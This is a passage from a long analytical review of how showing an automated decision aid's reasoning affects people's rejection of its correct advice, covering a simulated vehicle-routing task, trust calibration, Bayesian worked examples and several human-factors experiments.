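With low transparency, the participant sees the recommendation, a tall row for travel time and the map. Nothing on the screen shows that the Recommender missed the rain. She can still reject the advice, but only if she notices the rain and adds 6 to 20 herself. With medium transparency, she would see the Recommender's final score of 20 for vehicle 1, but she would have to do the same addition to know that the score is wrong.

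With high transparency, vehicle 1's bar also contains the figure 20, but no rain symbol appears above it. Since the map shows a rain symbol on vehicle 1's route, the participant can tell before doing any arithmetic that the Recommender did not account for the rain. She then needs only one sum to see that 26 is more than 24 and that she should choose Plan B.

But she has to look for the error, because most of the high display matches the bad advice. The table labels vehicle 1 "better" on travel time, its bar is shorter, and the green border surrounds it. All three follow from the same missed factor, so they add no evidence that the advice is correct. A participant who only glances at the labels and borders may be more convinced of the wrong answer than if she had seen the recommendation alone.

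The clue is also something missing from the display, which she may overlook more easily than a warning. Chen and colleagues describe a planned robot for infantry squads that would warn soldiers when it lacked information it needed, such as where to find cover from enemy fire. That works for gaps the robot can detect, but the Recommender has no record of the rain it missed, so it can't flag the omission.

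The Recommender can also miscalculate a factor, for example by adding 3 minutes for rain instead of 6. The rain symbol then appears above vehicle 1's bar with the figure 3 beside it, and the bar contains a final score of 23. Vehicle 1 still seems quicker than vehicle 2, so the advice is still wrong. To catch this error, a participant has to compare the amounts as well as check that every relevant symbol on the map also appears on the graph. When several factors are relevant, the Recommender can miss one and miscalculate another in the same mission.

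### Harmless errors

Now suppose the rain adds only 2 minutes. Vehicle 1 will take 22 minutes, which is still less than 24, so it is the right choice. If the Recommender misses the rain, its graph looks the same as when the rain added 6 minutes, with a score of 20 and no symbol, but this time its advice is correct. The omission leads to bad advice only if the rain adds more than vehicle 1's 4-minute lead.

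An error can be harmless for other reasons too. If the Recommender had missed rain that slowed vehicle 2, the true figures would have favoured vehicle 1 even more strongly. No mistake about fuel could change the right choice while travel time carried 80 per cent of the weight. Short makes a similar point about snow. If schools should close at six inches, a forecast that is two inches too low does no harm when it predicts three inches and five fall, but leads to the wrong decision when it predicts four and six fall.

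Someone who notices a fault therefore needs to work out what difference it makes before rejecting the advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the experimenters put harmless errors into 10 per cent of the missions in which the advice was correct, to discourage participants from choosing Plan B as soon as they noticed any error. Choosing Plan B in one of these missions would be disuse, even though the participant had spotted a real mistake.

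This shortcut causes few errors, though. In 100 missions with a 75 per cent reliable Recommender, 25 recommendations are wrong and 75 are right, and seven or eight of the right ones contain a harmless error. A participant who spotted every fault and chose Plan B each time would have no misuse and a disuse rate of about 10 per cent. She would be right in 92 or 93 missions, compared with 75 if she accepted every recommendation. A participant who found all the faults could therefore do very well without working out whether any of them mattered.

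In the earlier version of the task, participants also judged the Recommender's information, which tested this understanding directly. The correct response to a harmless error was to report that the information was inaccurate and still choose Plan A.

That experiment also counted harmless errors against the Recommender's reliability. Its "65 per cent reliable" aid gave both accurate information and the right plan in 65 per cent of missions. The aid's advice was correct more often than that, because the other 35 per cent included missions with harmless errors, in which the advice was still correct.

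## The argument from visible reasons to less disuse

An operator may reject correct advice because she trusts the aid too little in general, or because she doubts it on the wrong occasions. The argument for showing the aid's reasons mainly addresses the second problem. It connects what she sees on the screen to the advice she accepts through several steps, and critics dispute each one.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

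Lee and See define calibration as the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. They call it overtrust when a person trusts the system more than its abilities warrant, and distrust when a person trusts it less than they warrant.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If one aid is right 95 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and an operator trusts them almost equally, her trust has poor resolution.

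Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. An operator might trust the Recommender's travel times but not its fuel figures, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it rises and falls from moment to moment as the system's ability changes.

An operator can know an aid's average reliability exactly and still reject correct advice. Suppose she knows that her aid is right 65 per cent of the time, and accepts 65 of its next 100 recommendations. If those are the 65 correct ones, she makes no mistakes. If she picks them at random, as in probability matching, she can expect to decide correctly 54 or 55 times. If she accepts all 35 wrong recommendations and only 30 correct ones, she decides correctly 30 times.

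In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the two faults separately. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows an AI system's recommendation when it differs from her own answer. Reliance loss is the loss from following it too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, given how often she follows it.

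For example, suppose an operator and her aid disagree in 100 two-way decisions, and the aid is right in 60 of them. She follows it 40 times and is right in 25 of those. She keeps her own answer the other 60 times and is again right in 25, which makes 50 in all. Had she followed the aid equally often but chosen the best 40 cases, she would have been right 80 times. Had she also followed it as often as she should, and had the evidence to tell every case apart, she would have been right 100 times. Her reliance loss is therefore 20 decisions and her discrimination loss 30. (Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that combining the two parties could gain over the better one alone, here 40 decisions.)

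Telling this operator the aid's true reliability might correct her reliance loss, but to reduce her discrimination loss, she needs information that varies from case to case. Trial-by-trial trust calibration means matching one's trust to how likely each recommendation is to be correct, not only to the aid's average reliability.

Even someone who judged perfectly how likely each piece of advice was to be correct would sometimes reject correct advice (disuse) or accept wrong advice (misuse), because the evidence in a case does not always settle it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications for which an AI system gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definitions, a lender who accepts the advice both times has used it well once and misused it once, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and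 Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from a system that she can expect to do better than she would.

Researchers sometimes collect trust ratings for each case but assess calibration against the system's average performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a set of 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's performance over the whole set.

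Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though participants never saw the correct diagnoses and so had little to learn from. Which of the five sets participants saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the calibration of their ratings, and information they received beforehand explained only about 3 per cent more. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves. The system was more accurate on some sets than others, so people who gave the same ratings whichever set they saw would still have been better calibrated on some sets.

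All these measures need a correct answer to compare trust with. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions don't have one. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI system correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and injures his head. The system was right about the distance, but it is unclear whether he should have asked about distance, or whether he should have waited or turned back instead of choosing a path. Benk and Sokol add that an aid can change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

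They accept that calibration makes sense for "small-world" problems, in which people can list the options and outcomes in advance. The vehicle task is one of these, since anyone can work out the answer. Their objection therefore doesn't undermine the argument for transparency within the task, but it limits how far the argument extends beyond it. An officer at sea might doubt that travel time deserves 80 per cent of the weight, and a bar graph of the Recommender's sums would not help her decide whether it does.

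### The premises

Spelled out, the argument for transparency in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* has five premises.

1. Without reasons, an operator relies on the aid's record.
2. A poor record leads her to reject more advice, including correct advice.
3. The reasons on display differ between correct and incorrect advice.
4. The operator checks them.
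5. She lets what she finds outweigh the record.

If all five are true, an operator who can see the reasons will reject less of an unreliable aid's correct advice.

### Reliance on the record

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance (what a system does and has done), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator who sees only "Plan A" knows the Recommender's purpose and something of its general method from training. But she learns from each mission only whether it was right, so its record is the obvious guide to how far to trust it.

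Fok and Weld point out that someone who always defers to whichever party has the better record can never do better than that party, but someone who can check individual answers can. They imagine an AI system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Judged only by its record, the system should be ignored by a person who is 80 per cent accurate alone. But if she accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise works out her own, her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent.

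But an operator who isn't shown reasons probably has more than the record to go on. In the vehicle task, she can still work out the answer from the map. In Guo and colleagues' formal account, an explanation is a "garbling" of the case data and the recommendation, meaning that it only reworks them. A perfectly rational person who already had both would choose the same action with or without the explanation. On this view, the transparent display may save effort, but it adds no information about which vehicle is better.

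That is true of an ideal reasoner, but an operator with 25 seconds is not one. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, and give the example of a maze. Checking whether a maze has a way through can take a long search. If an aid answers yes and draws the path, a person only has to follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. The path was already in the maze, but drawing it saves her the search.

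Not every explanation saves this work. Fok and Weld expect that showing a person the path to the recommended exit would help little if she wants to know which of three exits is nearest, because she would still have to find the paths to the other two. Showing all three paths would let her compare them. The high transparency display allows this kind of comparison because it shows the Recommender's scores for both vehicles.

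People who can already solve a problem may not need the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from a large language model and said whether they knew the solution. Those who knew it judged most accurately when they saw the answer with no explanation.

An operator relies on the record to the extent that checking the advice herself would be too slow or too difficult, so the premise should hold better for a novice with 25 seconds to decide than for an expert with an hour.

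### From a poor record to rejection

Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accept more advice from a program when they think it is more reliable than they are, which supports the second premise. Lee and See add that trust can be volatile when it depends on one kind of information and is more stable when it has several supports. An operator who knows only the aid's record has no other basis for trusting it after a run of errors.

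One could reply that a poor record should make people more careful with an aid's advice, not dismissive of it. Theories of supervisory monitoring, which deal with how people divide their attention among instruments, assume that operators look at information more when they expect it to be worth the effort. On these theories, operators should scrutinise an unreliable aid more closely, and if they do, they should discover that much of its advice is correct.

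Whether they discover it depends on how well they can check. An operator who redoes the Recommender's sums from the map will sometimes miss a symbol or add wrongly, and her answer will differ from a correct recommendation. She then has to decide whether she or the aid made the mistake, and it is easy to blame an aid with a poor record. *Transparent Automated Advice* similarly describes disuse as a possible result of checking an unreliable aid too much. More checking can thus increase disuse if the checks are unreliable.

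### Reasons that reveal errors

Reasons help an operator tell good advice from bad only if they look different in the two cases. Fok and Weld doubt that they usually do. An AI system can give a believable reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a correct one. An operator who spots the bad reason may reject the correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no work.

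They illustrate the first problem with a film review. A system classifies the review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. But the review goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights finds nothing wrong. Highlighting works well for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, if the system highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names the town.

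Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies of AI explanations and ask whether people with an AI system outperformed both the system and people alone. They did in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification. They also did in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even when shown only the system's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory, but they classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results, so it isn't an independent test. Outperforming both the system and people alone is also a harder standard than reducing disuse.

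The operator also needs some knowledge of the task. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might learn about a classifier: the right answers to the task, the answers the model gives, and the cases where the two differ. Most explanations are derived from the model, so they can help someone predict its answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that a person with no knowledge of the task cannot use such explanations to recognise the model's errors. For example, someone who doesn't know where the prostate is cannot object when a diagnostic system bases its diagnosis on the wrong part of a scan.

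In one set of experiments, people agreed with a model's predictions more often when the experimenters removed their intuitions about the task, and also when an explanation fitted their intuitions. The second effect helps if the intuitions are sound, but a wrong recommendation can also gain support when its explanation fits a mistaken belief.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that, among participants who didn't know how to solve a problem, a summary of the model's reasoning did more harm than any other kind of explanation tested.

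The high transparency display mostly avoids these difficulties, because each of the Recommender's errors leaves a visible sign on the graph and participants know enough about the task to recognise it. The premise is therefore true of the vehicle task. The designer of another aid would have to show that its errors also leave visible signs and that its operators can recognise them.

### Checking the reasons

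A trace helps only operators who look for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of research on AI explanations, cites evidence that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Such people would accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

Skipping the check can also be sensible. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* notes that operators may limit their checking to manage their workload. Lee and See warn that making information available will not by itself produce appropriate trust, and that designers have to present it in a form that suits how people develop trust.

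Defenders of transparency can answer that an aid's poor record encourages people to check its advice. According to the monitoring theories, an operator has the most to gain from looking at the reasons when she expects the advice to be wrong fairly often, which is also when disuse is most likely. The premise is therefore more plausible for an unreliable aid than for a reliable one.

### Letting the reasons outweigh the record

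An operator who checks the Recommender's reasoning and finds nothing wrong may still think she has probably missed something, because its advice has misled her before. Lee and See give a reason to expect this. People infer how well a system performs from their understanding of how it works, and their trust is likely to suffer when those inferences conflict with what they have observed. An aid whose reasoning always looks sound but whose advice is often wrong would clearly create that conflict.

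This worry applies less when the operator can see why the aid went wrong. If she has found that a missing rain symbol caused each of its recent errors, those errors give her no reason to doubt a recommendation in which every symbol is present.

On this argument, an operator can accept a particular recommendation because she has checked it, even if she still regards the aid as unreliable. Visible reasons therefore do not have to increase her trust in the aid as a whole, which is consistent with the results of *Transparent Automated Advice*. *Transparent Automated Advice* measured trust with a questionnaire after all 120 missions. Participants trusted the 90 per cent reliable aid more than the 65 per cent reliable one, but those who saw more of the reasons did not trust their aid more.

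However, she should not let every fault she finds override the aid's record. How much weight the record and her check deserve depends on how reliable each is.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. An operator chooses between two options, and rejecting correct advice is as bad for her as accepting incorrect advice. When she checks the aid's reasons, she finds a fault in 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones. The faults in correct advice could be harmless errors like those in the vehicle task.

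Bayes' rule gives the probability that the advice is correct after the check. In its simplest form, it uses odds:

odds after the check = odds from the record × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the operator's check giving a particular result when the advice is correct, divided by the probability of that result when the advice is wrong. She finds no fault in 90 per cent of correct recommendations and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so finding no fault multiplies the odds that the advice is correct by 4.5. She finds a fault in 10 per cent of correct recommendations and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so finding one divides those odds by 8.

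If an aid is right 65 per cent of the time, the odds that a recommendation is correct are 65 to 35, or about 1.86 to 1. If the operator checks the reasons and finds no fault, the odds rise to about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If she finds a fault, they fall to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of 0.19. She should therefore accept the advice when she finds no fault and otherwise reject it. Out of 100 recommendations, she accepts 58.5 of the 65 correct ones and rejects 28 of the 35 wrong ones, so she is right 86.5 per cent of the time.

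If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that its advice is correct start at 9 to 1. A visible fault lowers them to 1.1 to 1, so the advice is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

| | 65 per cent reliable aid | 90 per cent reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that advice is correct if she finds no fault** | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| **Probability that advice is correct if she finds a fault** | 0.19 | 0.53 |
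| **Accuracy if she accepts everything** | 65% | 90% |
| **Accuracy if she rejects all advice with a fault** | 86.5% | 89% |

With the weaker aid, acting on the check raises her accuracy by 21.5 points. With the stronger aid, acting on the check would lower her accuracy by one point, because in every 100 recommendations she would reject 8 wrong ones and 9 correct ones. She does best to accept all of the stronger aid's recommendations, so the check doesn't help her there.

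The same reasoning applies to other figures. Let r be the aid's reliability, f the share of wrong recommendations in which she finds a fault, and g the share of correct ones. Compared with accepting everything, rejecting all faulty-looking advice changes her accuracy by:

f(1 − r) − gr

The first term is the wrong advice she catches, and the second is the correct advice she rejects. As r rises, there is less wrong advice to catch and more correct advice to reject, so the benefit shrinks whatever the values of f and g. In this example, it reaches zero at a reliability of about 89 per cent.

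A better check would help with the stronger aid as well. If the operator could always tell a harmless error from one that changed the answer, she would reject no correct advice. Her accuracy would rise from 90 to 98 per cent with the stronger aid and by more, from 65 to 93 per cent, with the weaker one. Without that check, the odds that the 90 per cent aid's faulty-looking advice is correct are 1.1 to 1, so she should reject it if accepting a wrong recommendation does over an eighth more harm than rejecting a right one.

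### How the check reduces disuse

An operator who knew the weaker aid's reliability and had no other evidence would accept all its advice, so her disuse rate would be zero and her misuse rate 100 per cent. Acting on the check would raise disuse to 10 per cent and lower misuse to 20 per cent, so the whole gain in accuracy would come from less misuse. Visible reasons can reduce disuse only if the operator would otherwise reject more correct advice than she does when she acts on the check.

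She might do so because her own way of checking is worse. Suppose that without the display she has to redo the sums in a hurry, and seems to find a fault in 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 30 per cent of correct ones. With the 65 per cent aid, advice that fails this check has a 48 per cent chance of being correct, so she is slightly better off rejecting it. She is then right 66.5 per cent of the time, and her disuse rate is 30 per cent. If the display improves her check to the earlier figures, disuse falls to 10 per cent and accuracy rises to 86.5 per cent. The display can do this even if everything in it was already on the map. With the 90 per cent aid, she should accept all the advice whichever check she uses, so her disuse rate is zero.

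She might also have too low an opinion of the aid. With the better check, anyone who puts the aid's reliability between about 18 and 89 per cent should accept its advice if the check finds no fault and reject it otherwise, so operators with very different estimates should make the same decisions. In the model that Strickland and colleagues fitted, an operator's estimate fell to 29 per cent after two errors in a row. With no other evidence, an operator with that estimate would reject the next recommendation. If she checked the reasons and found no fault, she would put the chance that it was correct at 65 per cent and accept it.

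Both routes imply that visible reasons should reduce disuse more with a weaker aid than with a stronger one, because operators have more cause to reject the weaker aid's advice. The gap in disuse between the two aids should therefore narrow.

Visible reasons may not reduce misuse of the stronger aid. An operator has no reason to spend any of her 25 seconds on a check that would not change her decision. If she has learned that the aid is nearly always right, she may therefore stop looking at its reasons and accept its occasional bad advice, even when the error is plain on the screen.

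## Experiments that vary both reliability and transparency

If the argument for visible reasons is right, showing an aid's reasons should reduce the rejection of correct advice more for a less reliable aid than for a more reliable one. Experimenters can test this only by varying reliability and transparency in the same experiment. An experiment with a single aid can show that reasons reduce rejection, but not that they make up for low reliability.

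Suppose people with a partial display reject 25 per cent of a weak aid's correct advice and 15 per cent of a strong aid's, while people with a full display reject 10 per cent of both. The full display reduces these rejections by 15 percentage points with the weak aid and by 5 with the strong one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

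### Vehicle missions with a weak and a strong aid

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested for this interaction in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Each participant worked with a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable, and saw the medium or high transparency display. The results below come from the study's abstract and later descriptions, some by members of the same group.

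Higher transparency eliminated the extra disuse that came with the 65 per cent aid but did not reduce the extra misuse that came with the 90 per cent aid. Participants who saw more of the reasons also decided faster and more accurately, rated their workload lower and found the system more usable. Chen and colleagues would expect the drop in workload, because the display spares the operator some calculations.

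Participants with the 90 per cent reliable aid were faster and more accurate than those with the 65 per cent reliable aid.

The misuse result is less precise than the disuse result. The 90 per cent aid made mistakes in only 12 of 120 missions, and some of those mistakes may have been harmless. Each participant therefore had at most 12 chances to accept bad advice from it, so accepting one more would have raised her misuse rate by at least eight points.

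Later descriptions of the experiment differ on whether transparency improved correct rejections. In the introduction to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft write that higher transparency improved the correct rejection of advice when reliability was low. In the discussion, they cite the same experiment as one that found no difference in correct rejection rates. Both statements could be true if the second refers to the average across the two aids, but the paper does not give this explanation.

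Accounts of the experiment's trust results differ too. The abstract reports greater trust only as an effect of higher reliability. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that transparency raised trust and describe their finding as consistent with this experiment, while Short describes an interaction in which transparency reduced the effect of reliability on trust. The argument doesn't depend on which account is right, because it doesn't require transparency to raise trust in the aid as a whole.

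Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft add that participants learned the aid's reliability before a block of missions. If participants believed what they were told, the extra disuse of the less reliable aid probably came more from how they checked its advice or used the stated reliability (by matching probabilities, for instance) than from misjudging its reliability. They might still have lowered their opinion of the aid after a run of errors.

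Two later experiments, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also found that higher transparency made people's use of advice more accurate. The aid in the first was 75 per cent reliable throughout. Neither experiment compared a less reliable aid with a more reliable one, so neither can confirm the interaction.

### Snowfall forecasts

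Short hypothesised that the interaction in the vehicle task would also appear in the school closure decision, and tested this in two experiments with 208 and 163 students. The forecasts led to the right decision 70 per cent of the time for one group and 90 per cent for the other. Each student saw ten forecasts with the raw data and ten without, from services with different names.

The data consisted of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, each red if the reading favoured heavy snow and black if it didn't, and a map of the storm, the school and the wind direction. The more of these four signs pointed to heavy snow, the more inches they indicated. Two signs meant four to six inches and three meant six to eight, but Short did not tell the students this. The signs could contradict the forecast only in the second experiment, where a forecast of seven inches might appear beside signs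 that pointed to five, the amount that actually fell.

In the first experiment, students followed the forecast about equally often with and without the data, but they made fewer correct decisions when they had the data. In the second, they followed the forecast less often when they had the data, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Higher reliability made students follow the forecasts more often in both experiments. The interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant in either experiment, though it was close in the first (p = 0.06).

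Short counted how often students followed a forecast, whether or not it was right, so she did not report disuse separately. Because there were only two options, disuse can still be worked out from the other figures. Let D be the share of forecasts that students followed, A the share of their decisions that were correct, and r the program's reliability. As before, H is the hit rate and F the misuse rate. Then:

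Hr + F(1 − r) = D

Hr + (1 − F)(1 − r) = A

The first equation adds up the correct and incorrect forecasts that students followed. The second adds up the correct forecasts they followed and the incorrect ones they rejected. Adding the equations removes F and gives:

H = (D + A + r − 1)/(2r)

In the second experiment, students using the program that was right 70 per cent of the time followed about 82 per cent of its forecasts and were right about as often as it was. These figures imply that they followed about 87 per cent of its correct forecasts (H ≈ 0.87) and rejected roughly 13 per cent. They also followed about 70 per cent of its incorrect ones.

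The formula also implies that students rejected more correct forecasts (disuse) when they had the data, the opposite of what happened in the vehicle task. For a given reliability, H falls whenever D + A falls. The data lowered A in the first experiment and D in the second, leaving the other term much the same each time. Misuse would have risen in the first experiment and fallen in the second, which makes sense because the data could expose an error only in the second. These inferences are rough because they treat nonsignificant differences as zero.

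Some of the drop in following may also have come from the forecasts themselves, because Short used different ones with and without the data. Students were less likely to follow forecasts close to six inches, the point at which the school should close. For the 70 per cent program, two of the ten forecasts with data were for exactly six inches, compared with one of the ten without.

Doubting forecasts near six inches was reasonable, because every consequential error in the experiments involved a forecast of between four and seven inches. Even without seeing any reasons, the students could tell from the forecast itself when it was more likely to mislead them, and to some extent they adjusted their trust case by case.

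The students also estimated the programs' error rates fairly well. Those with the 70 per cent program put its error rate at about 32 per cent on average, close to the true 30. Those with the 90 per cent program put its error rate at 16 per cent in one experiment and 18 in the other, but the true rate was 10. Students with the better program therefore underrated it, and they made fewer correct decisions than if they had followed all its forecasts.

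Short's results do not refute the explanation for the vehicle task, because her display showed data rather than how the program worked. The data were also in an unfamiliar code that confused several students. If anything, the snowfall experiments suggest that data alone can give people new reasons to reject correct advice, particularly if they don't know how to read them.

Short also mentions an unpublished study in which she and her co-authors found that transparency reduced the effect of reliability on trust and on how often people followed the aid. That finding is closer to the vehicle result, but following an aid is not the same as accepting its correct advice.

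### Coffee, soldiers, tanks and drones

Other experiments are less relevant, because the aid did something other than give advice or the experimenters measured something other than disuse.

Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, used a simulated coffee factory with an interface that was 65 or 95 per cent reliable and displayed either one line of information or several. On the positively worded items of one trust questionnaire, low reliability reduced participants' trust when the display was detailed but not when it was short. They suggest that participants could easily correct the system's failures and, with the short display, did not understand its history.

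The system in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) did not recommend anything, so this result is not direct evidence against showing a decision aid's reasons. Participants had to keep temperature and pressure within a target range, and reliability meant whether the system carried out their commands. The longer display added a history of earlier processes, which gave participants a clearer view of the system's past, and a clearer view of a poor record would likely lower trust. The argument for showing reasons concerns evidence about the present case.

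The effect also appeared on only one measure of trust. Lehman reports that a second questionnaire in the same experiment showed no effect of transparency or reliability.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied transparency when the aid is unreliable. According to Short, their participants monitored a team of soldiers on foot, with advice from automation that was 67 or 100 per cent reliable. Participants trusted the more reliable automation more, and reliability did not interact with transparency. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* adds that people lost confidence in the robot after it made a mistake, even when it showed its reasoning. This loss of confidence is compatible with the argument that showing an aid's reasons can reduce the rejection of its correct advice.

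Short also reviews an experiment with uncrewed vehicles in which reliability was 70 or 90 per cent. Transparency improved trust and performance, but again did not interact with reliability.

Lehman came closer to studying advice. He analysed data from 61 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while searching images of terrain for a tank. For each image, an aid reported "Tank Present" or "Tank Absent". Lehman told students that the aid had been right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. It gave either no explanation, one analysis with one reason, or two of each. For example, one reason was that traffic in the area resembled hostile movement patterns. Students had 15 seconds per image and could answer themselves or hand the task to the aid, which then answered for the rest of a block of five images.

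On a 12-point scale, students rated their trust in the 90 per cent aid at 9.5 on average and in the 60 per cent aid at 6.9. The amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust in either aid. Only 26 students ever handed over the task, and neither reliability nor explanation significantly affected how often students did so. One student never did because "it felt like giving up". Refusing to hand over to a 90 per cent reliable aid would count as disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's broad sense, but Lehman did not report how often students rejected correct recommendations.

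These null results are weak evidence against the argument. Lehman planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so he could easily have missed a small one. One student described spending about three seconds on each quarter of an image, which left only three seconds for the explanation and the joystick. The explanations also gave students little they could check. When the aid was wrong, its explanation gave a false analysis worded as confidently as a true one, and a student who doubted its claim about traffic still had to look for the tank.

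Longer explanations might do some harm. In an additional analysis of late blocks, after students had got to know the aid, Lehman found that trust fell as the amount of explanation rose. He suggests that the aid's errors came with more false information when the explanations were longer. But he did not plan this test in advance, and it used only one block for each amount of explanation.

In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) had 271 naval aviation trainees supervise several drones for 42 minutes with the help of three automated systems. Nobody told the trainees that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might falter. They then did better with that system and worse with one of the others.

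Devlin and colleagues compared performance before and after the alert, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the changes. The trainees also received a warning about one system, not the reasons for any particular recommendation. Still, the experiment suggests a drawback that tests with a single aid cannot reveal, which is that an operator who pays more attention to one system because of what she learns about it may have less attention for the rest.

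### Disuse, reliance and trust

Of the experiments in the table below, only the vehicle task directly tests whether transparency reduces the extra disuse of a less reliable aid.

| Experiment | Aid's reliability | Main measures | Disuse reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | 65 or 90% | Use of advice, judgement of its information, trust | Yes |
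| Short | 70 or 90% | Forecasts followed, accuracy, trust | No |
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | 65 or 95% | Trust | No |
| Lehman | 60 or 90% | Trust, handing over the task | No |
| Devlin and colleagues | Three systems of differing reliability | Joint performance of trainee and system | No |

Trust ratings don't reliably show whether people will follow advice. In Short's second experiment, students given the data trusted the forecasts more but followed them less. In both experiments, most students preferred the forecasts with data, and most wrongly thought those forecasts were more accurate. A designer who relied on these opinions would have concluded that the data made people more willing to follow the advice.

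The link between trust and behaviour also depends on which behaviour experimenters measure. Lehman found that students with more trust in the aid agreed with its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.60), but trust was barely correlated with how often they handed over the task (0.14). *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports relatively low correlations between trust and accepting advice in both of its experiments. Short cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which higher reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised people's dependence on the aid.

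### Other explanations for the narrower gap

In the vehicle experiment, a difference in disuse disappeared when participants saw more of the Recommender's reasoning. They may have examined the reasons, found no fault and let that outweigh the aid's record, but other processes could have produced the same result.

The display may simply have made people more willing to accept any advice, good or bad. Suppose that with medium transparency people reject 20 per cent of the weaker aid's correct advice and 10 per cent of the stronger aid's. Suppose also that high transparency lowers everyone's cut-off for accepting advice by 0.8 standard deviations, without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Disuse then falls to about 5 per cent with the weaker aid and 2 per cent with the stronger one. The gap shrinks from ten points to three, even though the display lowered the cut-off equally in both groups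 and nobody checked the advice. A three-point gap could easily go undetected in a moderately sized experiment.

A general shift towards agreement would also increase misuse, so the change in correct rejections matters. Greater agreement cannot be the whole explanation if participants with the weaker aid rejected more of its bad advice under high transparency, but it could still be part of it if their correct rejections did not change.

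Participants might also have used the display to work out the answer themselves. A participant could take the scores from the Recommender's graph, correct any that looked wrong and choose the better vehicle, without asking whether the Recommender had made a mistake. She would reject correct advice less often because she made fewer mistakes in her own calculations. She might never consider the aid's record, so the reasons would not need to outweigh it.

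The scoring is also a problem, because a hit required participants to judge the Recommender's information correctly as well as accept its correct advice. Suppose the 65 per cent aid makes a mistake in 35 of 100 missions, and 10 of those mistakes are harmless. Of its 75 correct recommendations, 13 per cent would then contain a mistake. If the 90 per cent aid makes 10 mistakes and 3 are harmless, only about 3 per cent of its correct recommendations would contain one. Participants who accepted all the correct advice but overlooked every harmless mistake would seem to disuse the 65 per cent aid more. High transparency could narrow that gap by making the mistakes easier to see, even if participants rejected just as much advice as before.

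Speed may also play a part. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* counted a mission as an incorrect response if the participant ran out of time. A display that helps people finish sooner can therefore lower the recorded disuse rate by reducing timeouts, even if participants never meant to reject the advice. This would matter less in the earlier experiment, where participants had up to 60 seconds. Faster decisions are also ambiguous evidence about checking, since people can save time by checking more efficiently or by checking less.

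Experimenters could separate some of these explanations by looking at individual missions. Participants who compare the graph with the map should handle recommendations differently depending on whether a symbol is missing or only an amount is wrong. If participants are merely more agreeable, the kind of error should matter less. Missions with harmless errors are especially informative, because someone who accepts every recommendation and calls all the information accurate would choose the right vehicle but misjudge the information.

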